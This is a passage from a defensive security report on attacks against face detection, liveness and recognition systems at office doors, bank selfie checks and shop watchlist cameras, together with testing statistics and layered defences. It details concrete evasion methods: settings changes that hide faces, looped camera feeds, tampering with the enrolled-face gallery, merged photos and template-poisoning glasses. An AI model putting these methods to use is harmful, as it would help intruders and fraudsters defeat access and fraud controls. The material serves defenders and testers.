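Attackers have already used flaws of this kind, including one in BioTime, ZKTeco's attendance software, which can connect to thousands of the company's terminals. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-38950*, the flaw let anyone read files on the server without logging in. ZKTeco fixed it in version 9.0.1, and in May 2025 CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

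In October 2026, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that attackers had broken into Dahua cameras and recorders, changed their settings and created accounts. Cybernews' *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting China-made Dahua cameras* adds that nobody knows who the attackers were or how many devices they reached. The emergency team suspects that the attackers found cameras by guessing serial numbers through Dahua's cloud service, which works even when a camera is behind a firewall.

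Nothing in these reports suggests that an attacker wanted to defeat face detection. In Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026), the suspected purpose was to observe missile damage. TechRadar's *Hackers are using security cameras to break into corporate networks* reports that intruders who entered 13 organisations through GeoVision camera software in November 2026 used the computers to mine cryptocurrency. The Ukrainian cases still matter to a shop with a watchlist camera because those attackers changed settings.

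### Settings that hide faces

An administrator can hide faces from a detector by changing settings in its ordinary menus. Suppose a shop's entrance camera hangs 2.5 m above the floor, points level and has a 90-degree horizontal view. The system searches its frames at their full size of 1920 by 1080 pixels. A face at the door, 4 m away, spans 38 pixels.

| Setting | Change | Effect at this entrance | Trace in the detection records |
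|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | From 0.85 to 0.95 | Misses more faces, probably small, dark or partly covered ones first | No scores below 0.95 |
| Minimum face size | From 30 to 60 pixels | Range falls from 5.1 m to 2.6 m | No boxes narrower than 60 pixels |
| Watched area | Leaves out a tenth of the picture at one side | A strip 0.8 m wide at the door goes unwatched | No boxes in that strip |
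| Frame rate | From 10 frames a second to 1 | Someone who crosses in two seconds appears in 2 frames instead of 20 | Timestamps a second apart |
| Camera angle | Tilted up by 20 degrees | Faces nearer than about 5.5 m fall below the picture | Few or no boxes, and a shifted background |

Any of these changes can look like sensible tuning. A larger minimum face size reduces false detections, and excluding part of the picture stops a poster from triggering the detector. Two settings that are reasonable separately can also cause the system to miss faces when combined. If the system waits for three detections before it compares a face, and someone lowers the frame rate to one a second, it will never compare the face of anyone who crosses the camera's view in two seconds.

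A quick test may not reveal that an attacker has raised the minimum face size to 60 pixels. A guard standing 2 m from the camera has a face 77 pixels wide, which the detector still finds. The test has to be done at the door, where the smallest faces that matter appear.

The matching threshold and the liveness switch don't affect detection, but they matter more at the office door than the settings in the table.

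### How a changed setting shows in the logs

The most direct evidence of a changed setting is a log entry that gives the account, the time, and the old and new values. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to erase the entry, so the device should send each one to another machine immediately. The operator can also export the settings every day and compare them with an approved copy. This reveals values reset by a software update and deliberate changes that left no log entry.

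A device under an attacker's control could return a false copy of its settings, but the detection records provide a second check because several of the changes cut off part of the normal range. Suppose one recorded face in five is usually narrower than 60 pixels. If the faces are independent, the chance that none of the next 50 is that narrow is about 1 in 70,000. A shop with four visitors a minute would notice the change in about 13 minutes. This check requires a record of the size, position and score of every detected face, which a log of only matches and door openings doesn't contain.

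An accomplice could change a setting for two minutes while a listed person walks in, then restore it. The gap would probably be too short to stand out in the detection statistics, but the configuration log would contain two entries close together. Comparing the number of detected faces with an independent count, such as one from a beam across the door, reveals longer gaps, whatever their cause.

### Looped and disconnected cameras

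An attacker on the camera network may be able to interfere with the video without taking over the camera. In 2019, the security company Sophos described how researchers placed themselves between a camera and its recorder, where they could block the connection or make the recorder show earlier footage instead of the live picture. *Heists go Hollywood with DefCon hacks* (Chapman, 2015) reports an earlier demonstration in which two researchers replaced a live feed with a loop of an uneventful scene.

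A disconnected camera gives the detector nothing to search. If the software then returns an empty list of faces, anyone relying on its output will think the shop is empty, so it has to report "no picture" and "no face" differently. If an attacker replays old footage in a loop, the detector searches those frames and misses everyone who is actually there. Unlike the bank, the shop owns both ends of the connection and can choose equipment that authenticates the video.

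Without authentication, the recorder can still check whether the frames follow on from one another. In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024), a test on vehicle cameras, the attacker stopped the camera and sent a still picture of a stop sign instead. Seven checks on frame numbers, timestamps and image content, used together, detected this basic attack. The frame-number check missed the start of the attack because the attacker had continued the camera's numbering. It raised an alarm when the real camera resumed with a different number, but it also raised a false alarm when the network lost a packet.

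The checks on image content would work less well on a fixed camera because they detect abrupt changes, and an old recording of the same doorway may contain none.

Repeated noise is a better sign of looped footage. Sensor noise makes two live frames of an empty corridor slightly different, while a loop repeats the same noise at regular intervals. Heavy compression can remove noise and cause false alarms. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (2025), a review, reports 99% accuracy for one method of finding duplicated frames, and 94% when the forger had also shuffled them. Both figures are for video that had not been processed further, such as by recompression.

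If the looped footage shows people, the detector's output also repeats, with the same boxes and scores in the same order. A recording from the previous day that plays only once has no such repetition, so the system would have to compare it with the archive to detect the replay.

The review also describes a check that uses Wi-Fi. People disturb radio signals as they move, so a disturbance without movement in the picture suggests a false feed. The check reacts slowly and can't locate which part of the picture is false. A simpler test is to switch a lamp in the camera's view on and off at random times and check that the picture changes with it.

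### False and altered records in the gallery

Attacks through enrolment affect matching but not detection. An intruder who has added their own photo to the door terminal walks up with an uncovered face. The detector finds the face, the liveness check correctly accepts a live person, the recogniser correctly matches the face with a record that shouldn't exist, and the door opens. A team that tested only the detector and the liveness check would miss this attack, so the threat model has to include the gallery of enrolled faces.

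An intruder who enrolls their own face as a new record does not affect anyone else's access. Replacing an employee's photo locks out that employee, who will usually complain. If the product allows several photos, the intruder can avoid this by adding a second one to the employee's record. The access log then records the intruder under the employee's name.

At the shop, the useful change for an attacker is often to delete a person from the watchlist. The detector still finds that person's face, but the system raises no alert. Someone with access to the watchlist can also replace the person's picture with a blurred one, which looks like a careless mistake.

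The operator can compare the gallery with the staff list every night and require a second person to approve each change. The operator can also use the recogniser to find similar templates under different names, which may mean that one person has two records, and dissimilar templates under one name, which may mean that two people share a record.

Poor enrolment photos cause errors even without an attacker. A program that takes the first detected face in the list, like the one in the OpenCV tutorial, may enrol a colleague in the background. Enrolment software should reject any photo with more than one detected face, or with a face too small to match well.

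**Merged photos** blend two people's faces into one picture that resembles both. If a company accepts photos that staff send in, or a bank relies on a document with a merged portrait, two people may pass as one. Recognisers often compare templates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is near 0 for unrelated people. A template exactly halfway between two unrelated people would have a similarity to each of

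cos 45° ≈ 0.71,

almost twice the tutorial's threshold of 0.363. A new picture never matches a person's own template perfectly. If its similarity to that template is *s*, its similarity to the merged one is about 0.71 × *s*, so it passes when *s* is at least 0.51. This is an idealised case, because a blend of two pictures need not produce a template exactly halfway between them.

Raising the threshold enough to stop merged photos would also reject many genuine people. A company can avoid the problem in its own door-entry system by taking each enrolment photo in person, but a bank has to rely on whoever issued the customer's identity document.

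### Templates that update themselves

Some systems add new pictures to a person's template after a successful match, to keep up with ageing, beards and new glasses. *Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, showed how an attacker could exploit this to gain permanent access. The attacker wears glasses with a pattern computed to make their face just similar enough to the victim's to pass. The system adds that picture to the victim's template. After several such visits, the template has shifted so far that the system accepts the attacker without the glasses.

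The attacker in the study had one photo of the victim and could not alter the stored template or the image data. The researchers simulated the attack by drawing the glasses onto photographs, and tried no commercial product. They used 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim, three recognition networks and three ways of comparing a new face with the stored pictures. Each victim started with ten stored pictures. An attack succeeded when the system accepted at least half of the attacker's photos without glasses. The ranges cover the three networks, with old and new pictures counting equally:

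| How the system compares a new face | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the closest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With a learned boundary around them | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The attacker knew the recognition network in these tests. When glasses computed for one network were tried on another, the success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5% and 30%. Physical glasses would probably do worse, because printing and lighting change the pattern. The victim's own rejection rate barely rose in the main tests, so a real victim would have little reason to complain.

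Lovisotto and colleagues also proposed detecting the attack by measuring the angle between successive template updates. The attacker's pictures all push the template towards one face, while normal changes move it in varying directions. The check caught more than 99% of attacks at the second attempt. At the setting where it missed malicious updates and wrongly flagged genuine ones at the same rate, that rate was about 5% to 8%, or up to 15% for people who sometimes wore glasses. A false alarm does little harm if the system only discards the update.

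The check needs two updates, so it may come too late for a system that compares each face with the closest stored picture. Such a system accepted the attacker in 38% to 61% of cases after one attempt. Requiring a PIN before every update prevents this, provided the attacker doesn't know the PIN.

It is unclear how many current products are open to the attack. Lovisotto and colleagues relied on documents from 2017 and 2018. At that time, Apple's Face ID updated its template automatically after a good match, while Microsoft's Windows Hello asked for a PIN or password before updating. The published tests of door terminals describe photos that an administrator enrols and don't mention automatic updates. A buyer should ask the supplier whether the terminal updates templates, whether updates need a closer match than entry does, and whether an administrator can restore an earlier template.

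## Testing the system and reading the results

The threat model lists suspected weaknesses, and tests on the installed system show which of them an attacker could use. Each result applies only to the camera, lighting, software version and settings that the testers used, so the owner of a door terminal or shop camera has reason to repeat the tests after each update. NIST similarly requires identity services to keep monitoring how well their fraud checks work.

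### Choosing the attacks

Testers should count the events that the threat model describes, because a detector error alone may do no harm.

| Deployment | Attack in the test | The attacker succeeds when | Unit to count | If the detector finds no face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door terminal | A stranger holds up an employee's photo | The door opens | One approach to the door | The attack fails |
| Selfie check | A tester shows the camera a photo or mask, or replaces the feed | The bank accepts the false identity | One session | The attack usually fails |
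| Shop camera | Someone on a test watchlist walks in disguised | Staff receive no alert | One visit | The attack succeeds if this lasts the whole visit |

Attack potential decides the order. If a printed photo opens the office door, nobody needs a silicone mask, so testers start with the cheapest attacks and work up to the level that the operator wants to resist. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sorts face attacks into three levels:

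| Level | Effort | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, no skill, ordinary equipment, a photo from social media | Printed photo, photo on a phone, video that cheap software made from one photo |
| B | Up to a week, some skill, a video or high-quality photo of the victim | Paper mask, video on a screen |
| C | More than a week, experts, special equipment | Silicone or 3D-printed mask, advanced deepfake on a screen |

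Certification requires six types of attack from level A and eight from level B, but none from level C, so a bank worried about silicone masks has to commission that test separately. The number of types can also overstate their variety, since prints from two models of printer count as two types. A buyer should therefore ask which types were tested.

The laboratory must design four of the level B types for the particular product. It also has to check that its photos and masks work, for example by confirming that a system with no liveness check matches them to the victim. Otherwise a bad print could make a weak product look secure.

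### Recording each stage separately

A single pass or fail doesn't show which component stopped an attack. Suppose testers hold up photos of employees at the door terminal 150 times, with these results:

| Stage | Attempts that reach it | Attempts that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a face | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Liveness check accepts it | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Recogniser matches it | 18 | 12 | 67% |
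| Whole system: door opens | 150 | 12 | 8% |

The door opens in 8% of attempts, but the liveness check accepts one in five of the photos it examines. If an update improves the detector so that it finds a face in all 150 photos, and the later stages perform as before, the door opens 20 times (13%) and is therefore less secure. An attacker who learns the right distance to hold the photo gets the same benefit without an update.

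A supplier could report this liveness result as an APCER of 20%, or as 12% by treating the 60 photos in which the detector found no face as attacks that the product stopped. The FIDO Alliance counts a missing response as a failed attack, because some products give no response when they recognise an attack. If a product doesn't respond to at least three items of one type, the laboratory may record 0% for that type and skip the rest. This is reasonable for measuring whether impostors get through, but it hides the difference between a good liveness check and a detector that happened to miss the photo. According to iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international test standard has separate measures for missing responses, the liveness decision and the whole system, and a buyer should ask for all three.

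A shop has to count a missing response as a successful attack. This reverses the FIDO rule, under which a perfect disguise would have a 0% success rate.

Testers also need to test genuine users at the same settings, since a check that rejects everyone stops every attack. For each attempt, the FIDO rules require a log of the time, the tester, the type of attempt, and the expected and actual outcomes. To help explain failures later, a team should also log the outcome of each stage, the device, the lighting and the distance.

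### Why the worst attack type comes first

An attacker who finds that a product rejects printed photos but accepts videos on a tablet will use a tablet. Testers therefore calculate the APCER for each type of attack and report the highest one first.

FIDO's certification for identity checks limits how often a product may accept each type of attack, and how often it may accept attacks across all types. It tests the whole system, so an attack counts only if the product accepts the attacker as the victim. For each type, testers use photos or masks of 15 people and make ten attempts with each, for a total of 150. The product may accept at most 7% of these, or 10 attempts. Across all 14 types, it may accept at most 4% of the 2,100 attempts, or 84.

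A product could meet the second limit, 4% overall, and still have a serious weakness. If it accepted 84 of the 150 attempts with one type and no attempts with any other type, it would meet the overall limit, yet an attacker who used that type would succeed 56% of the time. The separate limits are not enough on their own either, because a product that accepted 10 attempts of every type would meet each of them but exceed the overall limit, with 140 successes in total.

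Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* describes the first round of the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested products for remote identity checks. The median liveness check accepted 96% of genuine users but detected only 53% of attempts using the attack that worked best on the tested products.

When a laboratory tests many attack types, the worst result can be partly bad luck. Suppose a product's true acceptance rate is 4% for every type. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it accepts more than 10 of 150 is about 4% for a single type, but the chance that this happens for at least one of 14 types is about 43%. FIDO expects suppliers to aim well below its limits because results vary from test to test. A team that doubts a bad result should repeat that type of attack with new people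 and new photos instead of averaging it with the other types, which would hide it.

### How much a small test proves

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to

3 ÷ *n*.

By the rule of three, if an attack fails in all of 300 attempts, its true success rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If it fails in all of only 30 attempts, the rate could still be as high as about 10%, which is too high for a door that an intruder can approach every night.

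The confidence level also matters when comparing reports. FIDO uses 80% confidence for its matching tests, which changes the rule to 1.61 ÷ *n*. The same 300 attempts would give a limit of 0.54%, although the evidence is no stronger.

A product that passes with 10 successful attacks in 150 attempts has a measured attack success rate of 6.7%, but at 95% confidence its true rate could be as high as 11%. Laboratories switch off any limit on the number of tries during the test, while the rules allow up to five tries in use. If each try has a 7% chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker who uses all five succeeds 30% of the time.

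Repeated attempts by one tester are not independent. If a tester holds up the same photo 30 times, each attempt uses the same print, the same victim and much the same grip. A photo that fails because the victim's enrolled picture is ten years old will probably fail all 30 times, while a photo of the next employee might open the door at once. As with successive frames from one camera, the team can estimate how many separate attempts the test is worth:

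*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *r* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). For 15 people with ten attempts each and no successes:

| Similarity of one person's results (*r*) | Attempts the test is worth | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 79 | 3.7% |
| 0.3 | 41 | 7.1% |
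| 0.5 | 27 | 10.4% |
| 1 | 15 | 18.1% |

The formula is only a rough guide when there are no successes, because the test gives no information about *r*. It still shows why 30 testers with 30 different photos provide far more evidence than one tester with 30 tries.

If a test finds errors, the laboratory can estimate the uncertainty in the error rate by resampling. For matching errors, FIDO's method is to draw a new group of people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, and then draw from each person's attempts in the same way. The laboratory does this at least 1,000 times and checks how much the error rate varies. Drawing people first keeps each person's results together, so ten attempts by one person aren't treated as coming from ten different people. If the test found no errors, the method fails because every new sample also has none, and FIDO uses the simpler rule instead.

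An injection test needs less statistical analysis because a software route that has worked once will usually work again, whereas a photo may work at one angle and fail at another. In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025), an expert on the standard sums up the security tester's question as "did I get in or not?"

### The Homeland Security study

A liveness check that works in a bright office may reject most customers in a dark room. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for the Department of Homeland Security in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. The researchers ran the selfies through nine commercial liveness checks, each from a different supplier that had set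 it to reject 1% of genuine users.

The three conditions were office light, low light and automatic capture. In the first two, staff guided each volunteer and reviewed the pictures. The light level was at least 600 lux in the office condition and 0 to 20 lux in the low-light condition. In automatic capture, the volunteer followed on-screen instructions, and an app found the face, checked its size and position, and took the picture.

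A product met the target if its BPCER, or false-rejection rate, stayed below 3% on the worst of the three phones. A missing response counted as a rejection.

| Condition | Products that met the 3% limit | Average BPCER | Median BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light | 7 of 9 (78%) | 4% | 0% |
| Automatic capture | 4 of 9 (44%) | 8% | 2% |
| Low light | 1 of 9 (11%) | 14% | 4% |

One product rejected almost nobody in office light or with automatic capture. In low light, it rejected 66% of the volunteers on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. A buyer who had tested it only in an office would have ranked it among the best. The researchers estimate that results vary almost as much between phones as between suppliers.

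Automatic capture may not be the only cause of the drop from 78% to 44%, because the light in that condition was also warmer and came more from the front, and the apps cropped the pictures differently. The low-light winner is also less certain than it appears. Only about half the volunteers took part in the two guided conditions, so each phone contributed roughly 300 pictures. The winner's worst result, 2%, is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 4%.

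The study included no attacks, but its results matter for security because false rejections push operators to loosen thresholds. For a typical product, its statistical model predicts a BPCER (the share of genuine users rejected) of 1.4% in office light and 5.4% in low light. Suppose a bank checks 10,000 selfies a day, of which 50 are attacks. It would turn away about 140 genuine customers a day in office light and about 540 in low light. Those customers complain or go to another bank that day, while a fraudster who gets through may go unnoticed for months.

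Howard and colleagues warn that making the check more lenient to compensate for poor light can also let more attacks through in good light, where the product was working well. If the operator loosens the setting only for dark pictures, an attacker can get the more lenient check by switching off the lamp. A buyer should ask for APCER and BPCER measured at the same setting and check whether the operator has changed that setting since the test.

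### Common testing mistakes

Several shortcuts make a system look better than it is:

- Testing only the model. NIST (2023) measured software-only liveness algorithms on ordinary two-dimensional pictures. This is a fair way to compare algorithms, but it can't reveal a fault in a particular camera, detector or lock.
- Using ready-cropped faces. These skip the detector and the cropping code. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that some products in the US matching test had trouble as early as cropping and extracting the face from the identity document.
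- Using one phone. In low light, another product in the study by Howard and colleagues rejected 25% of volunteers on the iPhone but only 1% on the Samsung.
- Using one lighting level. FIDO tells laboratories to vary conditions such as lighting between a genuine user's attempts, but doesn't always make them test environments that would raise the number of false rejections.
- Treating a presentation-attack certificate as proof against injection. The certificate covers only attacks at the camera, and ISO/IEC (2023) also excludes the security of the whole system from the standard behind it. For injection, the 2025 FIDO rules require the laboratory only to review the supplier's documents.

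A bank can avoid the last mistake by buying a separate injection test. Biometric Update reports that the test laboratory iBeta began selling one for several kinds of device in June 2026.

### What public programmes test

The US rally is the most useful public source for a bank because it has tested face matching, document checks and liveness checks, and has measured the whole process. In the first round, about one in four genuine users failed to complete the whole process. The median success rates were 99% for matching, 96% for liveness and 79% for documents, which multiply to 75%. A supplier of any one component could therefore quote a higher success rate than customers would experience.

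The liveness results are consistent with the pressure to loosen thresholds. The first round tested 12 passive products, which examine a picture without asking the user to do anything. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight met the rally's limit for rejecting genuine users, but only one met the limit for accepting attacks. That product, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, so a product can do well on both measures. Three of the six active products, which ask the user to do something, met the limit for attacks. One of those three accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

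In September 2026, the department extended the programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The programme will test document products on genuine and fraudulent driving licences, identity cards and passport pages that their suppliers haven't seen, and suppliers can opt in to a test with digitally generated or altered documents. Some selfies in the matching test will be taken in low light. The programme also plans to update its presentation attacks regularly, so suppliers can't prepare for a fixed list.

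The deepfake test will compare detectors across different methods of making fakes. Each supplier has to contribute 1,000 deepfake images that its own product detects but that others may miss, so products will probably be tested on kinds of fakes they weren't trained on. However, a test on a collection of images measures only whether software recognises a false picture, not whether a virtual camera could get that picture into a bank's app.

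Biometric Update expected applications for the liveness and deepfake tests to open in December 2026 and testing to continue into 2027. Second-round results will appear under aliases unless a supplier agrees to be named, and the department plans to name suppliers by default from the third round. Until then, a buyer can ask a supplier whether it took part and which alias it had.

The British government runs a deepfake detection challenge with similar limits. Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new deepfake detection challenge* reports that the 2024 challenge gave participants about two million real and synthetic items for training and drew 17 submissions. The Home Office has invited participants for a 2026 edition.

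Neither programme tests whether someone can hide from a shop's entrance camera, so the shop has to test this itself. It can add 20 volunteers to a test watchlist and have each walk in twice, once with an uncovered face and once in a hat and medical mask. The uncovered walks show whether the system works at all at that entrance. If it raises an alert for all 20 disguised walks, the true escape rate for that disguise could still be as high as 14%.

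## Choosing defences and recording the remaining risk

After testing, an operator knows which attacks succeed and has to decide which to stop, which to make less profitable and which to accept. In the three example deployments, the attacks that rank first all cost little to repeat: a printed photo at the office door, an injected video in the selfie check, and a hat and medical mask at the shop.

### Changing the system or changing the model

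| Change | Attack it makes harder | Attack it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Card or PIN as well as a face | Photo at the door | Thief with both the card and a photo |
| Limits on new accounts | Any selfie fraud that aims to move money | Fraud that needs only a verified identity |
| Camera at head height | Hat and bowed head | Snood, computed patches |
| Refusal when no face is found | Hiding at a door or gate | Any convincing false face |
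| Human review | Wrong matches | Realistic fakes, missed faces |
| Retraining the detector for the site | Hiding by distance or angle | Photos, injected video |
| Model that looks for fakes | Crude face swaps | Genuine footage of the victim |
| Robust training | Computed patterns | Photos, injected video, hats |

The defences in the last three rows change a model, and the others change the system around it. A card reader or an account limit works the same way however good the false picture is, whereas a model's only input is the picture it receives.

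A card also makes accidental matches less likely. If a terminal holds records for 200 employees and wrongly matches a stranger to a given record once in 10,000 comparisons, a stranger without a card has about a 2% chance of matching somebody. When the card names one employee, the terminal makes one comparison and the chance falls to 0.01%.

Models that look for fakes are a weak substitute for such measures. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 fake images. Fewer than half scored above 60% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and simple JPEG compression made some detectors much worse.

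Changing the model helps most at the shop, where the main problem is missed faces and the operator can't ask shoppers for a card. Retraining a detector on footage from the site's own camera angle can recover many of those faces. Regular updates also shorten the life of computed patterns, as Raff and colleagues point out. In the earlier example, an expert charged $8,000 for patches that brought in $100 a visit. A thief who visits weekly needs 80 weeks to recover that fee, but will have taken in only $1,300 if an update breaks the pattern after 13 weeks. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, also warns wearers that a new software version may defeat clothing that used to work. An update may also let through a disguise that used to fail, so each update needs a new test.

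### The false-alarm sum

A check that catches 90% of attacks can still produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all sessions are genuine. Take 100,000 selfie sessions, of which 500 are attacks. If *a* is the share of sessions that are attacks, the share of flagged sessions that are attacks is

*a* × (1 − APCER) ÷ (*a* × (1 − APCER) + (1 − *a*) × BPCER).

The first two rows of the next table use the rates that Kurmankhojayev and colleagues measured for their virtual-camera check. The third row is hypothetical and combines their looser APCER with the 1.3% BPCER from Innovatrics' laboratory test of its iPhone software.

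| APCER | BPCER | Attacks stopped | Genuine users flagged | Attacks among all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 450 | 14,527 | 3.0% |
| 1% | 68.3% | 495 | 67,959 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 450 | 1,294 | 26% |

Moving from the first setting to the second stops 45 more attacks but flags 53,432 more genuine users, or nearly 1,200 for each extra attack stopped. At the second setting, only 0.7% of flagged sessions are attacks, little better than the 0.5% expected from picking sessions at random. This share rises when attacks are more common. During a wave of fraud in which one session in 20 is an attack, about 24% of the sessions flagged at the first setting would be attacks.

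A flag at the first setting is therefore a poor reason to refuse someone, but a reasonable one for a second check. Suppose the second check wrongly accepts 20% of attacks and wrongly rejects 3% of genuine users, and its errors are independent of the first check's errors. The bank can combine the two in different ways:

| Arrangement | Attacks that pass | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Second check alone, for everyone | 100 | 2,985 |
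| Both checks for everyone, refusal if either flags the session | 10 | 17,076 |
| Second check only for sessions that the first one flags | 140 | 436 |

The loose setting that Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend works only if the later layers check every session. In the last arrangement, no later layer checks the 50 attacks that the camera check misses.

### Layers that fail together

The figure of 10 attacks in the middle row comes from multiplying 10% by 20%, which is valid only if attacks that beat the camera check are no more likely than others to beat the second check. If every attack that beats the camera check also beats the second, 50 get through instead of 10. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks could let through from fewer than one to 50.

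Defences that examine the same picture are likely to fail together. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes a projected image that got past a face matcher, a liveness check and a merged-photo detector at the same time. In the attack's most successful case, the system accepted about 33% of the impostors. A bank that bought those three checks from three suppliers would have less protection than their separate test results suggest.

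An attacker can also choose a method that one layer can't detect. If all 500 attackers replaced frames after a real camera delivered them, the virtual-camera check would flag only about 73 of them, the same rate at which it flags honest sessions.

Checks that rely on different sources of information are less likely to share a weakness. Rantahalvari and colleagues record a phone's movement without asking the user to do anything extra, and this data comes from a different sensor than the picture. But someone who controls the whole phone may be able to falsify both. A call to a phone number that the bank obtained elsewhere doesn't depend on that device.

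Testers can measure how much the checks' misses overlap by running every check on every attack, even when an earlier check has stopped it. If one check misses 15 of 150 attacks and another misses 30, about three attacks would beat both if the errors were independent. If the testers find 12, the checks share a weakness and the bank should replace one of them with a different kind of check.

### What human reviewers can do

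People detect high-quality deepfakes at about chance level, according to *As good as chance*, which pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Newer fakes are even harder to recognise. In *DF26* (2026), student volunteers correctly judged 52.6% of the fake videos in a new collection, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two other collections. They correctly judged about 76% of the genuine videos in the new collection.

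If the bank's reviewers judged the 14,977 flagged sessions by eye, as accurately as the *DF26* volunteers did, they would accept 213 of the 450 attacks that the camera check had flagged and still refuse about 3,490 genuine customers. In total, 263 of the 500 attacks would pass, compared with 50 if the bank refused every flagged session. Bank staff might do better than students, but they would have to do much better for this review to be adequate.

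Feedback helps reviewers only a little. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) had people judge the same videos again after telling them which answers had been right. Average accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one collection and from 60% to 68% on another. Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't help. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants were right about 79% of genuine videos and 72% of fakes, but equally confident about both.

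Reviewers are more useful for comparing two faces. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of photos that commercial recognisers had wrongly matched, using the hardest pairs they could find at each of three threshold settings. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest setting and 21% at the strictest. They also rejected a third of the true matches, though those pairs were also chosen to be difficult.

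The rise from 8.5% to 21% is another example of layers that share a weakness, since faces similar enough to fool a strict recogniser also tend to fool people. The strict setting allows about 100 times fewer false matches than the loose one, but only about 40 times fewer after human review, because reviewers catch a smaller share of those that remain. The strict setting is still much safer overall, but an operator who multiplies the two error rates from separate tests will overestimate the protection.

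The choice of recogniser also matters, because reviewers' error rates varied nearly twofold between four recognisers of similar accuracy. Edakoth and colleagues used good photographs and didn't tell reviewers what the recogniser had decided. Shop staff see worse pictures and know that the system has raised an alert, so they may accept more false matches.

Two people checked each alert in the New Zealand supermarket trial, but Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology* reports nine cases in which staff still approached the wrong person, including two in which they asked the person to leave. The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties' *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* argues that the true number is uncertain because the stores kept poor records. It adds that the official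 inquiry listed a failure to remove poor watchlist pictures among the causes of one serious mistake.

For the selfie check, Haider, whose company sells identity checks, recommends giving reviewers a short script instead of asking them to spot fakes. Reviewers check whether the software flagged the device or camera and whether the applicant's details agree with one another, then decide whether to ask for a new picture on another device, a call to an independently verified number or a visit to a branch. The US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, lists a third-party webcam plug-in during a live check as a warning sign, along with device or location data that doesn't fit the identity document. Reviewers don't need to be good at recognising faces to judge such evidence.

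Reviewers can also audit sessions that nobody flagged, as Raff and colleagues recommend. At the 10% APCER setting, about one unflagged session in 1,700 is an attack, so an audit would need about 5,100 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Reviewers would also have to contact the customers instead of looking at their pictures.

### Who pays for a false rejection

The bank loses some business when it refuses a genuine customer, but the customer may lose access to an account or a payment. The same people tend to fail repeatedly because they have the same phone, webcam or dark room each time. A bank that counts only its own losses will set its thresholds too strictly, so it should offer refused customers another route and count how many need it.

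When a shop wrongly accuses someone, that person bears nearly all the harm. Știrile ProTV's *Mai mulți britanici au fost dați afară din magazine*, which draws on reporting by the Guardian, describes two British shoppers whom Facewatch had linked to thefts they say they didn't commit. Staff told Ian Clayton to leave a shop, and when he called the company, a recorded message told him to email instead. Jennie Sander had to send Facewatch a copy of her passport to find out why she was on its list. The shop then said it no longer had any evidence, and after seven months the data protection regulator had not answered her complaint.

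In both cases the fault was in the watchlist, so a better detector or recogniser would only have found these people more reliably. The remedy is to check entries before adding them and keep the evidence for as long as each entry stays on the list. The New Zealand trial also limited who could be affected. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, staff could not add children or people they thought vulnerable, and stores did not share their lists. During the trial, the operator also raised the match threshold for alerts from 90% to 92.5%.

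False alerts can also affect some groups more than others. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that London's Metropolitan Police wrongly flagged ten people in a year, eight of them Black. The force made 962 arrests after deployments in that period, none of them following a false alert. When few people on the watchlist pass the camera, even a very low error rate can make most alerts wrong. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, describes a British Transport Police pilot that scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false.

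### The completed record

The record below gives the attack potential for devising an attack and for repeating it. The scores for adding a false staff record and replacing the shop's video are new, and as rough as the earlier ones. Adding a false staff record takes up to a week, some skill and access to the office network. Replacing the video takes an expert up to two weeks and requires access to the camera network.

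| | Door terminal | Selfie check | Shop camera |
|---|---|---|---|
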